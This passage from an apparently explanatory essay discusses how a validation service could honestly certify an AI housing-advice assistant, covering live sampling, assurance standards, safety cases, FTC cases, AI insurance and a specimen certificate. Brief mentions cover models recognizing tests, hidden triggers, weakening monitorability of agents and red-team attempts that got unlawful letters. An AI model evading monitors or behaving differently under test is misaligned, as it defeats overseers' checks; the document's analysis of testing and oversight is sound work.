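After any of these changes, the old sample supports no bound on the new system unless someone can show that the change doesn't affect the certified property. Repeating the test takes a lawyer about 50 hours at a minute per reply, so a developer that released a new version every week would need more than one full-time lawyer. To check the deposit cap, software could pick out the figure in each reply so that the lawyers read only the replies where the figure or its context had changed, but they would have to read every reply again to check that none was misleading.

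### Keeping a certificate current

The most direct remedy is to test the replies that tenants actually receive. Each week the service draws a random sample of real conversations for lawyers to read. The sample reflects the current mix of questions and share of hostile users, as well as the model version, instructions and tools in use. Whether the model can recognize a test matters much less, because the service selects conversations only after the model has answered a real person. Hsu and Arnesen report that OpenAI is starting to track the gap between its safety tests and real use, which would show how far it can trust the tests.

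Live sampling is slow to detect rare faults. In September, when version 4 misstates the cap in about four replies in a thousand, lawyers who read 100 replies a week have an 80% chance of finding at least one mistake within four weeks. If the assistant gives 50,000 replies a week, it will have misinformed about 800 tenants in those four weeks. The service also needs tenants' consent or a way to remove personal details, and if only some tenants agree, their questions may not be typical.

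Random samples are even less suited to finding attackers. If one conversation in a thousand is hostile, a sample of 100 replies a week will include a hostile one about every ten weeks. Software has to search all the traffic to find such cases. When Anthropic searched its internal transcripts for further security incidents, a first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. This kind of search misses anything the first scan doesn't flag. Catching agents this way may also get harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let monitors catch agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

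Live sampling works best alongside pre-release tests, which can catch a fault before it reaches anyone. The service can re-test after every change to the model, its instructions or its tools, and use live samples to find unannounced changes. Großmann likewise wants people to keep monitoring AI systems and reassessing which uses need restricting, instead of relying only on one-time certification.

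An expiry date limits how long an outdated certificate can mislead people, but whoever sets it has to guess how fast things will change. A six-month certificate issued in April would still have been valid when the students arrived in September. A certificate set to expire once weekly rents made up 4% of questions would have expired in time, but only if someone was tracking that percentage.

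## What a validation service could truthfully certify

Besides setting an expiry date, the service has to decide how strongly to word the rest of the certificate. Accountants, product certifiers and safety engineers have long made promises about things they could check only in part, and each profession words these promises in its own way.

### How accountants grade a promise

Many accountants follow *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), a standard from the international board that writes auditing rules (the IAASB), when they report on something other than past financial results, such as a company's data security. It defines two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to "an acceptably low level", then gives an opinion, such as "The developer's statement is correct in all important respects." For limited assurance,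 the practitioner does less work, accepts a higher risk, and gives a more guarded conclusion, such as "We found nothing to make us think the statement is wrong."

Neither level amounts to certainty, and the definitions give no percentage. A 95% confidence bound accounts only for the risk of an unlucky sample. The developer might also have supplied the wrong version, or the lawyers might have read carelessly, so a tight bound alone is not enough for reasonable assurance.

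Under the standard, a practitioner judges something against criteria, which a list of written rules supplies and the phrase "behaves ethically" does not. The standard also counts omissions as misstatements, so a developer's report that includes its one clean test but leaves out four failed ones is misstated even if every sentence in it is true. If a practitioner cannot get enough evidence for either level, and qualifying the conclusion would not solve the problem, the practitioner must decline to give a conclusion or, where the law allows, resign.

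In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, an accountant carries out steps that the client has chosen and reports the results without drawing a conclusion, so the work is not assurance. A per-output verdict is closest to this kind of engagement, because the service runs the same checks on every reply and nobody considers whether they are enough for that particular reply. The service can therefore truthfully certify that a reply passed 40 checks, but not that it is reasonably assured the reply is right.

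A model certificate can give reasonable assurance about the deposit cap, because the rule is exact and the sample can be large. For hidden triggers, the service could offer at most limited assurance, because its testers can only report that they looked and found none. For "not misleading", it could give assurance about how often a named panel of lawyers would object to a reply.

A process attestation suits what the IAASB calls an attestation engagement, in which the developer states that it followed its procedures and the service checks that statement against the records. The service may reach reasonable assurance if the records are complete, but it should offer limited assurance at most if it has only interviewed three employees and read a few files. To cite the ISAE 3000 standard on its certificates, a start-up would need to follow ethical rules and quality controls at least as demanding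 as those that bind accountants.

### Product standards and safety cases

A product certifier tests a product against a named standard and lets the manufacturer display a mark. This works well for kettles, because the standard lists properties that a laboratory can measure and kettles are much alike. The Center for Democracy and Technology describes some policy proposals that would have independent organisations certify AI models against specific claims or requirements in a similar way. But somebody must first write requirements that a tester can apply. The security specialist Zeltser notes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that one existing standard, ISO 42001, covers how a company manages its AI, not how its agents behave. A certificate under ISO 42001 is therefore a process attestation, even if the developer displays it next to the assistant.

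Engineers in fields such as nuclear power and railways write safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the housing assistant, the main claim might be "Version 6 is safe enough to advise tenants this winter." Four further claims could support it:

- The deposit calculator is correct, which a proof can show.
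- The assistant rarely misstates the cap, which a sample can show.
- It rarely misleads by omission, according to a panel of lawyers.
- The developer would notice if any of this changed, because lawyers read a sample of live replies every week.

The service's three products can all supply evidence for a safety case, but none establishes its main claim. Anthropic's August risk report has a similar structure, so METR could accept its conclusion while doubting some of the support. A safety case can fail if its writers leave something out. If they forget that some tenants pay weekly, those tenants may get wrong figures even if all the evidence is good. A service can truthfully certify that it checked the evidence for each claim and looked for missing claims, but its view that the argument is good enough is a professional judgment.

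### What regulators do about unsupported claims

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has acted against several companies that promised more than they could show. The closest case to a validation service is Workado, which advertised its program for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC's April 2025 complaint, the program was 53% accurate in independent tests on general-purpose text, little better than chance. The FTC alleged that the underlying model had been trained or fine-tuned to classify only academic writing. A validation service would make the same mistake if it tested its judge on one kind of text and advertised the result for every kind.

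The FTC's final order bars Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" when it makes them. The company must also keep that evidence, notify customers and file compliance reports.

IntelliVision, which sells facial recognition software, claimed that its product had "zero gender or racial bias". In December 2024 the FTC alleged that the company had no evidence for this, and that it had trained the software on images of about 100,000 people, not the millions it advertised. The FTC's final order forbids IntelliVision to claim a lack of bias unless reliable testing supports the claim, and no sample is large enough to support a claim of zero bias.

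Evolv Technologies sold AI scanners that screen people for weapons. Everything-PR, a site about public relations, reports that a November 2024 order bars Evolv from making unsupported claims about detection and false alarms, and gave some schools 60 days to cancel their contracts. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 in total over an "Active Listening" marketing service they had allegedly misdescribed. All of these cases ended in settlements, so they are better evidence of what the agency will pursue than of what a court would decide.

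The FTC has become more lenient about what AI products do. In December 2025 it set aside its order against Rytr, whose software wrote customer reviews, because the original complaint had not shown a breach of the law, according to Mondaq. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes a "dual approach", in which the FTC has cut back on cases about AI products' capabilities but still pursues companies that lie about them. False certificates would be among the lies it still pursues.

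A developer may also have to explain how it has steered its model. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on what it calls the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. Inside Privacy (2026) explains that the statement responds to an executive order about developers who alter outputs to satisfy state laws. A developer that trains its assistant to follow a fairness policy could reduce the risk of misleading users by publishing the policy.

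European rules also put the burden of proof on the seller. Britain's advertising code requires advertisers to hold documentary evidence for objective claims before publishing them. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading claims to consumers and lets authorities require a trader to show that a factual claim is accurate. A regulator could easily test a claimed failure rate under rules like these. The claim that a model is "ethical" would be harder to disprove because the developer could defend it as an opinion, but "provably ethical" implies that a proof exists.

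### Paying for failures

A seller who cannot promise that a product will never fail can still promise to pay when it does. A warranty is such a promise, and an insurer makes a similar one in return for a premium. The housing developer could honestly offer £500 to every tenant the assistant misinforms about the cap, without knowing how to prevent every mistake.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up launched in 2025, combines insurance with certification. Its standard, AIUC-1, has more than 50 controls for AI agents, with annual audits and quarterly technical tests, according to Zeltser. Schellman, the firm that Desai runs, was the first accredited auditor. The Cloud Security Alliance says the tests check for problems such as unsafe use of tools and harmful outputs. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that AIUC also offers suppliers and their customers liability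 cover for agent failures. AIUC co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that agents that pass the audit could get better terms, much as drivers pay less to insure cars with airbags.

ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, was the first company to get such a policy. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that certification involves more than 5,000 simulated attacks. If an agent withstood 5,000 attacks drawn independently from those it would face in use, the 95% bound would still allow about one successful attack in 1,670, and a tester's simulations are not a random sample of real attacks. *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, a sales page from the certifier BSI, promises help in showing that agents are "safe, secure, and reliable enough" for business use. Knowing what failure rate counts as "enough" would be more useful.

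Zeltser is wary of AIUC-1 because the supplier chooses which agent to certify and who audits it, while AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this to the credit-rating agencies that were paid by the companies they rated, and whose inflated ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that AIUC loses money if certified agents fail.

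The founders' response is convincing for failures that lead to claims. But a tenant misled by the carpet reply will probably never find out, so she won't file a claim and the insurer won't lose money. Insurance therefore gives AIUC little reason to test for mistakes like that. Zeltser also warns that a supplier can satisfy some of the controls on safety and social effects with documents alone. For those controls, the certificate is only a process attestation.

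Developers' existing insurance may not cover their AI. Rosanes (2026), in *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*, reports that the insurer Cowbell now sells separate cover for AI agents, as more standard policies add exclusions. Insurance provides money after a covered failure, but the existence of a policy is weak evidence about how often failures happen.

### A specimen certificate

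Amer and colleagues say a defensible assurance should state the policy, the outputs or actions it covers, the assumptions behind it, the evidence for anything not proved, the known exclusions, and who can respond to a challenge. They also want to know what is lost through a restriction, so a certificate should report how often the assistant refuses to answer. The specimen below applies this to the housing assistant, with every detail invented. Version 6 came after the developer fixed the fault with weekly rents.

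| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Main finding** | At 95% confidence, version 6 misstates the deposit cap in fewer than 1 in 3,000 replies to questions like those tested |
| **System** | Version 6 at temperature 1.0, with the system prompt of 2 November 2026 and no tools. The service confirmed on the developer's servers that tenants receive this version |
| **Policy** | Rule 7 of the developer's 40 rules: "Any legal maximum stated for a deposit must equal two months' rent" |
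| **Test questions** | 12,000, drawn at random from questions about deposit limits that tenants asked in September and October 2026 and agreed to share. One in five gave a weekly rent |
| **Judge** | A housing lawyer read each reply, and a second checked anything the first flagged. They caught 492 of 500 misstatements that the service had planted among the replies |
| **Result** | No misstatements in 12,000 replies, one per question. The assistant declined to answer 240 of the questions |
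| **Attempts** | This was the only test of version 6, and the service fixed the sample size in advance |
| **Second finding** | Three lawyers read 1,500 replies about deductions, drawn in the same way. At least two of them called 12 replies misleading. At 95% confidence, such a panel would object to fewer than 1.3% of replies |
| **Hostile users** | Five testers made 300 attempts to obtain a letter demanding an unlawful deposit, and 6 succeeded. The main finding does not cover people who try to get a wrong answer |
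| **Not covered** | The developer's other rules, languages other than English, hidden triggers, and whether the advice is ethical |
| **Expiry** | 28 February 2027. Sooner if the developer changes the model, settings, instructions or tools, if the law changes, or if weekly rents exceed 21% of questions |
| **Conflicts of interest** | The developer paid a fixed fee of £45,000, due whatever the result. It also buys per-output verdicts from the service, which use a different judge |
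| **Duty to report** | The developer reports every misstatement it learns of within five working days, and the service publishes the number. More than five in one week suspends the certificate |
| **Challenges** | Any tenant or landlord may complain to the service's head of assessment, who can suspend the certificate |

The main finding allows for both chance and the lawyers' misses. The service split the permitted 5% error equally between the sample and the measurement of the lawyers' miss rate, which produced a limit of about 1 in 3,150. This assumes that real misstatements are as easy to spot as planted ones. One misstatement in the sample would have weakened the limit to about 1 in 2,100, and the service could not have issued this certificate.

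The 21% figure comes from the margin between 1 in 3,150 and 1 in 3,000. If questions about weekly rents rise from 20% to 21% of the total, they become 1.05 times as common, so the failure rate can rise by at most 5%, which would use up the whole margin. A developer that expected more weekly tenants could pay for a separate sample of their questions.

The duty to report cannot require suspension after one mistake. If the assistant answers 15,000 questions about deposit limits a week, an error rate of 1 in 3,000 would produce an average of five misstatements a week. A newspaper could find a misinformed tenant every week and the certificate could still be correct. The service should explain this to the developer before it signs.

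The second finding is the closest the service can honestly come to certifying that the replies are "not misleading". It is a panel's opinion, so the certificate should name the lawyers and publish their instructions. The result also depends heavily on the use of a majority vote. If at least one lawyer objected to 95 of the 1,500 replies, a service that counted any single objection could have reported 6.3% instead of 0.8% from the same reading.

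### Sorting the claims

A developer will want to shorten the certificate for its advertising, and the shorter version may mean something different. The service's contract should therefore specify which wordings the developer may use. The table sorts some likely wordings.

| Claim | Why it belongs in this group |
|---|---|
| **Supportable as stated** | |
| "Below 1 in 3,000 on this test set" | The lawyers found no misstatements in 12,000 replies |
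| "This filter blocks every reply that contains a phrase on this list" | A simple program can do this, and anyone can check the program |
| "Housing lawyers read 12,000 replies before release" | Records can confirm it, though it describes the process and not the advice |
| **Supportable only with named conditions** | |
| "Fewer than 1 in 3,000 replies misstate the cap" | True only for the version, settings, questions and dates on the certificate |
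| "No violation of these 40 rules as formalised" | The software must withhold every reply that fails or that it cannot fully check, and the translation into logic must be correct |
| "99% accurate" | The seller must name the measure and the data, as Amazon's figure for its rule checker shows |
| "Insured against AI errors" | Depends on the policy's limits and exclusions |
| **Not supportable** | |
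| "Provably ethical" | A proof can only show that something meets a specification, and no agreed specification of "ethical" exists |
| "Free of bias" | No finite sample of replies can show a rate of zero, and people disagree about what counts as bias |
| "Blocks all harmful code and nothing else" | No guard can do this if the model can write any program |
| "Nobody can get round our safeguards" | Tests cover only the attackers and methods that somebody tried |

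The first claim in the table is weaker than it sounds because it covers only 12,000 particular replies, not the new reply a tenant gets when she asks a new question. Since it concerns only those replies, it needs no confidence bound. It would be false only if the lawyers had overlooked at least four misstatements. If they miss each one 3% of the time, independently, the chance of missing four out of four is less than one in a million. The "fewer than 1 in 3,000 replies" version is more useful to the tenant, but it needs the conditions.

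"No violation of these 40 rules as formalised" could move to the first group if the assistant filled in a form instead of writing prose. A program could then check each field directly, without the risk of translation errors. The guarantee would still cover only the 40 rules, and the tenant might find a form less helpful than a conversation.

### Whether anyone would buy it

The obvious objection is that a developer won't pay £45,000 for a certificate with a page of exceptions. The developer wants to put "certified ethical" on its home page, and a rival service will sell it that label for less. Customers have no reason to pay more for a careful certificate if they can't tell it from a careless one.

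Shorter wording solves part of the problem. "Tested on 12,000 real questions about deposit limits, with no wrong figures found" is true and makes a good advertisement. The conditions can go on a linked page as long as the short version does not mislead without them.

Some buyers also need to know which conditions a certificate covers. Zeltser advises companies reviewing an AIUC-1 certificate to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results. An insurer could use the error limit in the specimen to help set a price, which it couldn't do with a certificate that said only "certified ethical". In the 13 weeks before the specimen expires, the assistant would answer about 195,000 questions about deposit limits. At the certified limit it would misstate the cap 65 times on average, so a warranty of £500 per mistake would cost about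 £32,500.

Financial auditors already sell hedged statements that offer only reasonable assurance. But companies often buy audits because a law or a lender requires them, and few would buy one just to impress customers. Companies may likewise buy a similarly hedged certificate for a language model only if insurers, large customers or legislators require it.

The law gives a careful service only limited help against a careless one. In the US, a company that breaks a final order can face a civil penalty of up to $53,088 for each violation, according to the FTC. But the penalty applies only once an order exists, and the terms the agency announced for Workado and IntelliVision did not include a payment for the original claims. A service could sell bold certificates profitably for years before anyone checks them. The objection is therefore strongest when a developer wants only a badge, and weakest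 when its customers or insurer will have to pay for the assistant's mistakes.
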